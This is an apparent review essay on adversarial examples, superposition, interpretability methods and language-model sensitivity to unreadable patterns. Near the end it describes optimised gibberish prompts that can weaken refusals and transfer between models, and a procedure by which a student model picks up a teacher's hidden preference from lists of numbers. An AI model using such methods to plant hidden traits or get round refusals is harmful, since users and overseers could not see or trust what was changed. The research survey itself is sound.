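| Bottleneck of 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one dimension per class, the network learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attacks failed. The accuracies in that column are still below 100%, probably because they also include inputs the network already got wrong and inputs whose true class changed.

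These results also suggest that overlap between features matters more than their number. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions, but 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

Stevinson and colleagues also used the task to study whether attacks transfer between networks. They trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, 5% of attacks on one network also worked on another. This rose to 33% when classes tended to appear in pairs, and to 98% when the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to appear together. Networks trained on more structured data also had more similar arrangements of class directions.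 They proved that if two networks' arrangements differ only by a rotation or reflection, the same perturbations are optimal for both, because rotations and reflections preserve every overlap.

All of these networks had learned the same predictive patterns, the sums of the blocks, yet attacks hardly transferred between them when the inputs were independent. Attacks of this kind transfer only if the networks also store the shared patterns in similar arrangements. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by shared patterns alone, which doesn't account for this result.

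### Overlap in image classifiers

Image classifiers often have more classes than dimensions in their last layer. ResNet18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 activations. If the class directions were evenly spread, the √(k/d) formula would give an amplification of only 1.4, so overlap between classes in the last layer cannot explain much by itself.

Stevinson and colleagues looked for signs of interference in vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a series of patches. They trained the networks with a bottleneck before the class scores. For each successful attack, they used the scores' gradients with respect to the pixels to calculate how far the perturbation pushed each class's score. They compared these shifts with the overlap between each class direction and w_t − w_s, leaving out classes s and t. The table gives the average correlation between the shifts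 and the overlaps.

| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The correlation weakens as the bottleneck widens, as Stevinson and colleagues predicted, and they found the same trend with two other architectures. But part of the correlation comes from the design. In the narrowest CIFAR-10 network, all ten scores are weighted sums of the same two numbers, so nearly any perturbation would move them in a pattern that the weights determine. The correlations show which other scores an attack moves, but not that overlap makes the attack possible.

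The accuracies under attack are evidence against overlap in the last layer being the main cause of the vulnerability. When Stevinson and colleagues widened the CIFAR-10 bottleneck from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Ordinary accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under an attack with ε = 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Among the pictures that the networks classified correctly without the attack, the share misclassified under attack rose from about 80% to 85%. In the synthetic task, by contrast, removing the bottleneck had removed the vulnerability.

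Stevinson and colleagues interpret these numbers differently. Accuracy on pictures with blur, noise and similar defects rose along with ordinary accuracy, so they conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of low capacity. That is reasonable, but they measured only the class directions at the end of the network, so overlap in earlier layers could still be important. They say their evidence shows that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and they expect it to matter most where capacity is limited.

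They also found signs of interference in a network without a built-in bottleneck. When they penalised large weights more strongly in a transformer, the number of principal components needed to hold 95% of the variance in its representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that regularisation may create vulnerabilities. In the models of Tanay and Griffin and of Melamed and colleagues, however, the same kind of penalty made networks more robust. Both effects could occur, because shrinking the weights along useless directions also leaves fewer dimensions for the useful ones.

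If narrow layers force features to overlap more, a deep, narrow network should be more vulnerable to adversarial examples than a shallow, wide one of the same size and accuracy. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. One reply is that two networks with the same number of neurons and the same features may have the same amount of superposition overall. But if every layer must pass on the same information about a picture, a narrow layer has to pack it more densely. To settle this, researchers would need to count the features in each layer, which no one can yet do reliably.

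### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If robustness requires less overlap, adversarial training should reduce superposition in real networks too. Since nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, researchers have to measure its superposition indirectly.

Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders to compare superposition across networks. They took ResNet18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and trained autoencoders on the outputs of four stages of each network. With the same number of dictionary entries per activation vector, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this to mean that those networks had less superposition, since activations are easier to reconstruct when they represent fewer features, and they could not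 think of another explanation.

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, so its activations may vary in fewer ways. That would make them easier to rebuild even if the remaining feature directions overlapped as much as before. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations to the same mean and variance, but this removes only differences of scale.

The attacks also activated more dictionary entries, as one would expect if a perturbation pushes on many features at once. In the last stage, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. The increase does not necessarily come from interference, because an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures might need extra entries for any unfamiliar activation vector.

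Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted features in a different way and found that adversarial training can raise the count. They calculated the share pᵢ of a sparse autoencoder's total activation that belongs to each dictionary entry, and defined the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If 40 entries have equal shares, F is 40, and if one entry has nearly the whole total, F is close to 1. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

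On two-class tasks, adversarial training raised the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. On ten-class tasks, it lowered the number by up to 60%. The number also fell in small networks and rose in large ones. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the later layers rose as much as fourfold. This growth was smaller in narrower versions of the network. Bereska and colleagues concluded that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and reduces the number of features when it does not.

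This contradicts the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but not necessarily the measurements by Gorton and Lewis. A robust network could use more features across the whole dataset but fewer for any one picture. An autoencoder limited to a few entries per picture would rebuild its activations well, even though the effective number of features was higher. The two teams also used different datasets, and neither measured the angles between feature directions. Bereska and colleagues warn that their count depends on the quality of the autoencoder and is more useful for comparing networks than as an absolute number.

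A higher feature count also doesn't show that interference is harmless. In Gorton and Lewis's toy models, some robust networks were less vulnerable to attack than their amount of superposition would suggest, so adversarial training may sometimes rearrange features instead of removing them. Bereska and colleagues leave the causal question open.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) examines which features adversarial training removes. Elimadi used the toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, making 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested. Standard networks kept all 100 when features were present in 10% or 12% of inputs. Elimadi equated the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, and concluded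 that adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards them.

The match is exact, but the experiment's design makes it unsurprising. The attacks were a tenth as long as the average input, or about 1 with these settings. That is roughly five times the largest value a weak feature can have, so an attack could easily overwhelm any of them. Dropping a weak feature also adds at most 0.04 to the network's squared error, compared with 36 for a strong feature. And the task has no labels, so none of the features is useful for predicting one. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by removing features too weak to survive an attack, but it does not show that the features removed from an image classifier are the ones that made it both accurate and fragile.

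### Superposition and non-robust features

Superposition cannot replace the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues, because predictive patterns can be fragile without superposition. The two-number classifier described earlier has a separate weight for each input, so its features don't have to overlap, but it still fails under attack because its best evidence is faint. Yin and colleagues likewise found that photographs contain predictive high-frequency patterns that people barely see. These patterns are in the photographs however a network stores them.

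Superposition can also cause adversarial examples on its own, at least in small networks. In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, a network with enough dimensions had no adversarial examples, so the data did not force it to rely on fragile features. The networks became vulnerable only when a bottleneck left them with too few dimensions.

But the definition of Ilyas and colleagues also covers this case. The readout wᵢ·h is a function of the input. If feature i indicates the label, the readout predicts the label on ordinary inputs, and an adversary may be able to reverse that prediction by making small changes to the features that overlap with feature i. The readout is then a useful, non-robust feature, even if feature i itself is hard to change directly. Goh built such mixtures by hand when he contaminated a robust feature with a useless one, and superposition produces them when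 a network stores many features in little space. In such cases, superposition explains how the network comes to have a non-robust feature.

Gorton and Lewis also suggest that superposition explains why networks learn from perturbed, mislabelled pictures. They propose that the perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". The worked example makes this plausible, because the best perturbation for feature i is proportional to the overlaps wⱼ·wᵢ, which are also the weights the network's readout gives each feature. A second network that learned those weights from the perturbations would read ordinary inputs as well as the first does. But with fixed targets, the visible object also predicts the wrong label perfectly, and overlap does not explain why the second network would rely on the faint pattern instead. That is easier to explain if the faint patterns are themselves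 good evidence for the class, as Ilyas and colleagues believe.

Superposition, then, may be one cause of non-robust features in image classifiers, but how much it contributes is unknown. A direct test would change how much features overlap inside an image classifier while keeping its data and accuracy the same, and then measure its robustness. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this. Stevinson and colleagues reduced the overlap in the last layer by widening that layer, but the classifier remained almost as easy to fool.

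## What interpretability methods lose when they rank directions by size

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their account of adversarial examples that, as long as models use non-robust features, we cannot expect explanations "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". They criticised methods that simplify or smooth the explanation of a trained network, which in their view hide features that the network uses.

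### Saliency maps and the gradients of robust models

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of a picture matters to a network's output. The simplest kind plots the gradient of a class score. For standard networks these maps often look like noise, but they may be accurate. In the two-number task described earlier, the most accurate classifier computes x₁ + 200x₂, so its gradient is (1, 200) for every input. If x₂ measured a faint speckle spread across a picture, an accurate map would show the speckle and almost nothing else. Smoothing the map would hide the speckle, even though it is the classifier's best evidence.

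An attribution map can also look sensible but reveal little about the model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that a then-popular class of pixel-attribution methods produced maps that did not depend on whether the network had been trained. This failure is specific to those methods and unrelated to non-robust features, but it shows that people cannot judge an explanation by how reasonable it looks.

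Adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues observed that their gradients look more meaningful to people, and Gorton and Lewis cite another 2019 paper by Engstrom and colleagues as finding that the networks' neurons correspond to recognisable concepts. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to reduced superposition. Ilyas and colleagues instead point to the theorem that robust training turns the gradient towards the line between the class means.

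On either account, the clearer picture is of a different model. Robust training in the two-number task cut the weight on x₂ from 200 to 50 and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs from 98.7% to 96.3%, so the new classifier's gradient does not explain the old classifier. This supports the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that people have to change the training to get a more understandable model.

Their claim is weaker if "human-meaningful" includes explanations in words or mathematics. x₂ is invisible on a plot with equal scales, but it is easy to understand as a small number with very little noise. People can also describe and measure the high-frequency patterns that Yin and colleagues found in photographs. But an analyst has to find a faint pattern before describing it, and many methods start with large patterns.

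### Three rankings of the same directions

The table ranks the two inputs of that classifier in three ways. It also includes z, a direction like the one in the earlier example of a useless weight. The classifier has a weight of 10 on z, even though z is unrelated to the label and the data has a standard deviation of only 0.001 along it.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |
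| Typical effect on the score (weight × standard deviation) | 1.41 | 4.47 | 0.01 |
| Change in the score per unit of movement | 1 | 200 | 10 |

Direction x₁ has 4,000 times the variance of x₂ but only about a third of its typical effect. It ranks last by sensitivity, below even the useless direction.

Suppose an analyst keeps only x₁, which holds more than 99.9% of the variance. The classifier's accuracy falls from 98.7% to 84.1%, so errors become about twelve times as common. The simplified classifier still keeps about 70% of the original's advantage over guessing, so the loss looks milder by that measure. Keeping only the first principal component gives the same accuracy, because that component is x₁ plus a trace of x₂.

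The second and third rankings are useful for different purposes. z hardly affects the score on ordinary inputs, so we can leave it out when explaining the classifier's usual decisions. But moving an input along z changes the score ten times as much as moving it the same distance along x₁, so we need z to explain how the classifier fails under attack.

### Equally important features with unequal variance

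Directions with little variance can also matter to the output of a trained network. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to compute an easy and a hard feature of strings of binary digits. When they kept only the top two principal components of its last layer before the output, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components instead, accuracy fell less on the hard feature than on the easy one.

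To test whether these directions control the output, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between each fact's "present" and "absent" activation patterns and added multiples of it to the activations. Moving along the easy fact's direction flipped every easy answer and no hard ones. Moving along the hard fact's direction did the reverse, unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the hard answers took a smaller change because the hard fact's two patterns were closer together. They noted that this might make features with little variance less robust to perturbations.

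How much variance a feature takes up depends partly on training. Features that the networks learned earlier took up more variance, as did features present in half the inputs rather than a tenth, even though the networks eventually computed all of them accurately. Training on the harder feature first narrowed the gap between hard and easy features but did not close it. The gap also arises because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

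An analyst cannot correct for this by assuming that simple features always look too large. ResNets trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape gave the most variance to shape, although colour was the easiest to learn. With three objects in each picture and different questions, the order changed. In ResNets trained on ImageNet, a more realistic setting, Fel and colleagues found that simpler features also tended to matter more to the network's decisions. Variance can therefore be a fair guide to importance on average and still miss particular features.

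The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by checking whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained only on easy tasks, which could not do the hard tasks.

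### Language-model directions with little direct effect on the vocabulary

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to this vector. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. The logit lens, a popular interpretability method, applies the same matrix to the vectors in earlier layers to see which tokens would already score highest. It therefore misses any direction that the matrix shrinks almost to zero.

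Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, sorted the directions in Llama 2 models by how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to them, and called the weakest 5% "dark". In the 13-billion-parameter model, these are 256 of 5,120 dimensions. When Cancedda filtered the dark directions out of one early layer's output, the model predicted text poorly, even when the filter kept all the others.

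Most of this effect comes from the first token. Attention heads, the parts of the model that copy information between tokens, must each distribute a fixed total of attention even when they have nothing useful to copy. They put the excess on the first token, known as an attention sink. Its vector is very long and lies almost entirely in the dark directions, so copying from it hardly changes the predicted next word. Without the dark directions, the model often produced repetitive text, perhaps because its heads copied too much from other tokens. When Cancedda kept the dark directions and instead removed a different quarter of all directions after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

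Cancedda also swapped dark components between prompts, which leaves the first token unchanged because it is the same in every prompt. The swap did no special damage, and Cancedda concluded that the dark directions mainly serve attention sinks.

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* that the dark components have another use at later tokens. They left the first token alone and shuffled these components among the other tokens in four consecutive layers. They then gave the model a passage containing an altered fact and checked whether the model favoured the passage's answer over the real one. As a control, they shuffled other directions, chosen to do the same damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

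| Test | No change | Control shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, follows the passage | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, recalls facts about cities | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, follows the passage | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalls facts about cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Shuffling the dark directions made the model worse at using the passage but barely affected its recall of facts. It made the real answer more likely, but also made a plausible answer more likely that was in neither the passage nor the model's memory. So the directions seem to help the model use a passage rather than suppress what it remembers. The effect is much weaker in Llama, which fell only from 96% to 92% on a second set of misleading passages.

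These results are consistent with Cancedda's measurements. Cancedda judged the swap by average loss on ordinary text, and Kuleshova and colleagues also found that dark interventions in most layers changed this loss little. This average can hide the loss of a specific ability, just as total variance can hide a feature.

Some neurons affect the output without favouring any word. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied last-layer neurons that write almost exclusively to directions the unembedding matrix nearly cancels. These neurons have large output weights even though training penalises large weights, which suggests that the neurons are useful. They act through layer normalisation, which divides the vector by its standard deviation just before the unembedding.

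Suppose the rest of the vector has length 10 and such a neuron adds a perpendicular component of length 10. The total length becomes 14.1, so normalisation shrinks the visible part by an extra factor of √2. If the best word led the second-best by 4 points, its lead falls to 2.8. The model becomes less confident, as the odds between the two words drop from about 55 to 1 to about 17 to 1, but the best word still ranks first.

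Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism in GPT-2 Small by holding the normalisation factor fixed. This removed most of the effect that some of their six selected neurons had on the loss, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. On repeated text, these selected neurons lower the model's confidence, which limits the loss when it confidently predicts the wrong continuation. Direct logit attribution would miss them because it measures only what each component adds directly to the word scores. Ranking by effect on the output therefore works only if it includes indirect effects.

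### What sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild

Standard sparse autoencoders learn by minimising squared error, so they favour directions of high variance, and Lampinen and colleagues warned that they may neglect other directions that matter. How serious this is depends on what the reconstruction error contains. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an early and worrying finding by Gurnee that replacing a language model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss more than a random perturbation of the same length did.

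Heimersheim, Mendel and Lee later found that this gap disappears when the comparison perturbation points along the difference between two real activation vectors. Random directions evidently affect these models less than directions in which the activations really vary. Reconstruction errors therefore do harm, but not an unusual amount for their size.

Engels and colleagues split the errors of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models into two parts. A linear function of the original activations could predict the first part, which averaged about half of the error but ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. The researchers think this part contains features that a larger dictionary would learn. As dictionaries grew, the second part stayed about the same size in the middle layers if the number of active entries was fixed. Autoencoders trained on the second part reconstructed it less accurately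 than those trained on the first, and their features were less interpretable.

Each part of the reconstruction error raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. Simply enlarging the dictionary may therefore leave an error that still affects the output. But a proportional effect on average loss is little evidence about any single direction within the error, which could still contain a small direction that one behaviour depends on. Braun and colleagues cite work by Marks and colleagues in which a significant share of some features' causal effect passed through the reconstruction error.

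### Dictionaries and gradients that follow the output

One remedy is to train the dictionary on the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced a layer's activations with the reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and minimised

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖a‖₁.

Here y is the original model's next-token probabilities, ŷ is its probabilities with the reconstruction in place, and KL measures how far apart they are. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty. The table compares three dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, whose loss without any replacement is 3.139.

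| Training target | Entries active at a time | Entries in use overall | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

A dictionary trained to match the model's output preserved about as much of the model's performance as the standard dictionary, with fewer than half as many active entries. Much of what the standard dictionary rebuilt therefore had little effect on the model's prediction of the next word.

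However, a dictionary that preserves the output may still change how the model computes it. With the output-only dictionary in place, activations in later layers differed much more from the original ones than they did with the standard dictionary. The third dictionary reduces this risk by also matching later activations, but that makes reconstruction error a criterion again, this time in later layers. Both new dictionaries took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the standard one, and the output-only dictionary learned different features from different random starts.

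Braun and colleagues define an important feature as one that helps to explain the network's behaviour on its training distribution. This definition matches the second of the three rankings, so the method should find x₂. It would probably omit z, although an adversary could use it.

Another remedy weights directions by the gradient. If g is the gradient of the output at a given input, the directions to which the output is most sensitive on average are the leading eigenvectors of

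G = E[ggᵀ].

For the two-number classifier, the gradient g is always (1, 200), and the leading direction is within 0.3 degrees of x₂. Multiplying the sensitivity to each direction by the standard deviation of the data along that direction gives the ranking by typical effect. But in a deep network, the gradient changes from input to input and describes only the effect of small changes. It can also vanish where the network is overconfident, as Tsilivis and colleagues found with networks trained on the "robust" pictures. A direction can then seem harmless until a larger change moves the input into a region where the network's output is sensitive to it.

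### Interventions that make an inactive direction look important

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing a direction and observing what the model does. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, store some activations, and insert them while the model runs on another input. To patch only a direction v of length 1, they replace the second input's activation vector h_B with

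h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v,

where h_A is the vector for the first input. If the output changes to match the first input, the direction seems to carry the relevant information. Makelov and colleagues showed that this conclusion can be wrong.

In their smallest example, a network turns a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first activation varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero, so the output depends on x only through the third.

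Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs determines how far the patch moves the activations, and this movement switches on h₂, which changes the output. The result makes the direction look as if it carries the input's value, even though patching h₁ or h₂ alone would have left the output at 1.

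Language models have plenty of room for such combinations. A feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 internal activations and reduces them to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the internal dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues tested one of these layers on unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go shopping, John gives some milk to someone, and the model should fill in "Mary". They looked for information about which of the two names came first. They used an optimisation method to find the direction in the layer's internal activations that best changed the answer when patched, and used the same method to find a direction in the residual stream. They derived a third direction from the gradient of the attention that certain heads pay to each name.

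| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All internal activations of the layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. Patching one direction in the layer had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, which slightly helped the model. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect by itself eliminated most of the effect, as expected if that part had been activating an otherwise inactive part. Patching the direction in the residual stream still produced a fall of 127.5% after a similar removal. The gradient direction also remained effective,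 so following the output's gradient can find a direction that the model really uses.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling this an illusion. It argues that the removal test would also reject h₃, the direction that carries the signal in the small network. Most of h₃ lies in directions that don't affect the output. Removing that part and patching with the rest changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

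That figure depends on leaving the remainder shorter than one unit. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling it to length 1 to increase the loss, but rescaling changes the output all the way to 5. The illusory direction gives the same result, because this network's output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and both remainders point along it. The removal test therefore cannot distinguish the true direction from the illusory one here, and the results from GPT-2 are better evidence.

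Wu and colleagues' other objection is that the patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They pointed out that the measure of preference can fall by half while the answer hardly changes. For example, if the patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the measure falls by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same signal, and that three with an effect of about that size would reliably change the answer.

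Both sides found the name information in the residual stream and little of it in this layer, so they disagree mostly about what to call the result. Someone who saw only the successful patch could still draw the wrong conclusion about this layer.

A patch can also go wrong by creating activations that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoders, shift activations in this way. They distinguish harmless shifts, along directions that later layers ignore, from "pernicious" ones that activate hidden pathways. In the small network, patching h₃ also gives activations that no input produces, (1, 0, 5). This shift is harmless because the result differs from the natural (5, 0, 5) only in h₁, which the output ignores. The illusory patch, however,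 requires a non-zero h₂.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty for moving patched activations away from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced these shifts without making the patches less successful. It reduces shifts of every kind, so it doesn't identify which ones are pernicious. Grant and colleagues present it only as a first step.

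### Saying what an explanation leaves out

An inactive direction does not help explain a network's ordinary behaviour, but it may be essential to explaining failures under attack if some input can activate it. Ordinary inputs barely vary along z, but an adversary can move an input along it. In the small network, no input makes h₂ non-zero, so even an adversary who controls the input cannot exploit it. High sensitivity inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the network is vulnerable.

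A coarse-grained explanation, which deliberately leaves out detail, should define what it can leave out by stating which inputs it covers, how large a change to them it allows, and which output it must preserve. For example, an explanation of the two-number classifier that omits z is accurate enough for ordinary inputs, but not for inputs that an adversary may move along z.

Tests on ordinary data will not reveal this kind of gap. In an experiment cited by Lampinen and colleagues, Friedman and colleagues simplified a transformer by keeping only the top principal components of its keys and queries, the vectors its attention heads compare. The simplified model was accurate on data like its training data but failed on harder test sets that the original handled better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the harder cases depend on complicated features with little variance.

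The claim of Ilyas and colleagues also needs such a criterion. An explanation in recognisable patterns can be faithful enough for a stated set of inputs and a stated output, even if the model also uses non-robust features. For a standard image classifier, that set can include adversarially perturbed pictures only if the explanation also covers the directions that the perturbations exploit.

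## Language models: text and training data with effects readers cannot see

The "dark" directions in language models are faint inside the network, which readers don't see. It is a separate question whether language models respond to patterns in text that people cannot make sense of, as image classifiers do to patterns in pixels. Ilyas and colleagues' account does not carry over directly, because it defines a non-robust feature by what an adversary can do within a budget ε, and text has no obvious equivalent of ε.

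An adversary can change a pixel by 1/255, but a token either stays the same or becomes a different token, and a reader can see the difference. The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of distance, because deleting "not" changes one word and reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. The model converts each token to a vector, and distances between vectors are continuous, but most points between two tokens' vectors correspond to no text. Researchers have not agreed on a norm for measuring changes to text, as ℓ2 and ℓ∞ measure changes to images.

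A non-robust feature of text could still be defined more loosely, as a pattern that predicts or steers a model's output, means nothing to readers, and disappears or reverses after small edits, such as replacing or reordering a few tokens. "Predicts" is the stronger condition because the pattern must go with the correct output in ordinary text, as Ilyas and colleagues require for images. A string that only steers a model may exploit a quirk that ordinary text never triggers, which would make it the counterpart of an adversarial bug.

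### Prompts that look like gibberish

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled prompts that have the same effect as readable ones. (The theorem about weights left over from initialisation is by a different Melamed.) They measured how far a prompt p is from an original prompt p* by

E[ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ],

where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer d, and the average runs over answers that the model writes in response to p*. The distance is zero if both prompts lead to the same distribution of answers.

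For each of 100 instructions, they generated 100 answers with Vicuna-7B, an open language model, and searched for the prompt that made those answers most likely. Ordinary gradient descent does not work on discrete tokens, so the search used the gradient only to pick candidate replacements, tried some of them, and kept the best. The most successful version started from GPT-4's guess at the original instruction.

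The search turned the instruction "Name two ways to aerate soil" into "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", at a distance of 3.7. GPT-4's readable guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", was at a distance of 19.4. With natural logarithms, an answer generated from the original instruction is typically about 40 times as likely under that instruction as under the garbled prompt, and about 270 million times as likely as under the readable guess. The garbled prompt was closer than GPT-4's guess for 92% of the instructions.

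To test transfer, Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 garbled prompts to other models and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 3. On Vicuna-7B itself, 71% of the answers got the top rating, compared with 75% for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, the only one of the 14 models below 50%.

This is less surprising given that the garbled prompt still contains "aerate soil" and most of "ways", from which a person could also guess the request. But the strange tokens matter too. When the researchers replaced single tokens with a marker for "unknown", the output usually changed more for garbled prompts than for the originals, so the garbled prompts are fragile in the way the definition requires. However, they measured this on the models used in the search. The strange tokens may refine the effect on one model, while the readable fragments account for most of the transfer.

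Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for strings from which two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could reconstruct a given passage. The search began with the passage's words in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them. The researchers then put the final string in front of an ordinary question about the passage. Some passages described invented things, so that a model could not answer from memory, and others were simple arithmetic problems. The table compares accuracy with the original passage, the optimised string and the shuffled starting point, which serves as a control for the original words that remain in the optimised string.

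| Passages | Models | Original | Shuffled words | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | The two used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts | Five others | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic | The two used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Arithmetic | Five others | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The search added about 26 percentage points for the five other models, including GPT-4o, on both kinds of passage. The strings therefore contain more than the original words, and what they add is not specific to the two models used in the search. Still, most of the effect comes from the original words. Removing a token that also occurs in the original passage tends to change the model's activations more than removing any other, and strings built without the original words worked much less well. Duan and colleagues describe the process as filtering out noise and then working out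 how the remaining keywords fit together. This is more like reading a damaged message than like classifying a dog picture as a cat because of an invisible pattern.

Duan and colleagues also trained models on such strings. They took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, replaced each instruction with an optimised string, and left the answers readable. These models did about as well on general benchmarks as models trained on the readable instructions. For Llama-3-70B, the average score was 0.748 with optimised instructions and 0.760 with readable ones, but only 0.631 with blank ones. For Gemma-2-9B, the average was 0.605 with either optimised or readable instructions and 0.582 with blank ones, so nearly all the benefit in that model came from the answers.

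A further experiment comes closer to testing whether models can learn the odd patterns. After training on garbled arithmetic problems, models solved 31.8% of new garbled problems, compared with 20.6% after training on the same problems in plain English. The garbling therefore has some regularity that models can learn. But that regularity may come from the search procedure, since garbled problems of this kind do not occur in ordinary text.

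Optimised strings may also be easier to interpret than they look. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied machine-generated prompts for six language models and found that experts could reliably identify the most influential tokens afterwards. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected the output. Some of the changes they made to these prompts had similar effects on natural sentences, which suggests that the prompts exploit the way models ordinarily process text. Optimised strings can also weaken a model's refusals, and sometimes transfer to other models.

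### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

The most striking evidence about language comes from training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a "student" model acquires a trait of a "teacher" model from data that seem unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure they repeated:

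1. They instruct the teacher to love, say, wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on these lists, without the instruction about wolves.
4. They ask this student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, has a standard opening instruction that begins "You are Qwen". With that instruction, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. The share reached 97.9% when the instruction named ChatGPT instead of Qwen in both training and testing. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and with code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

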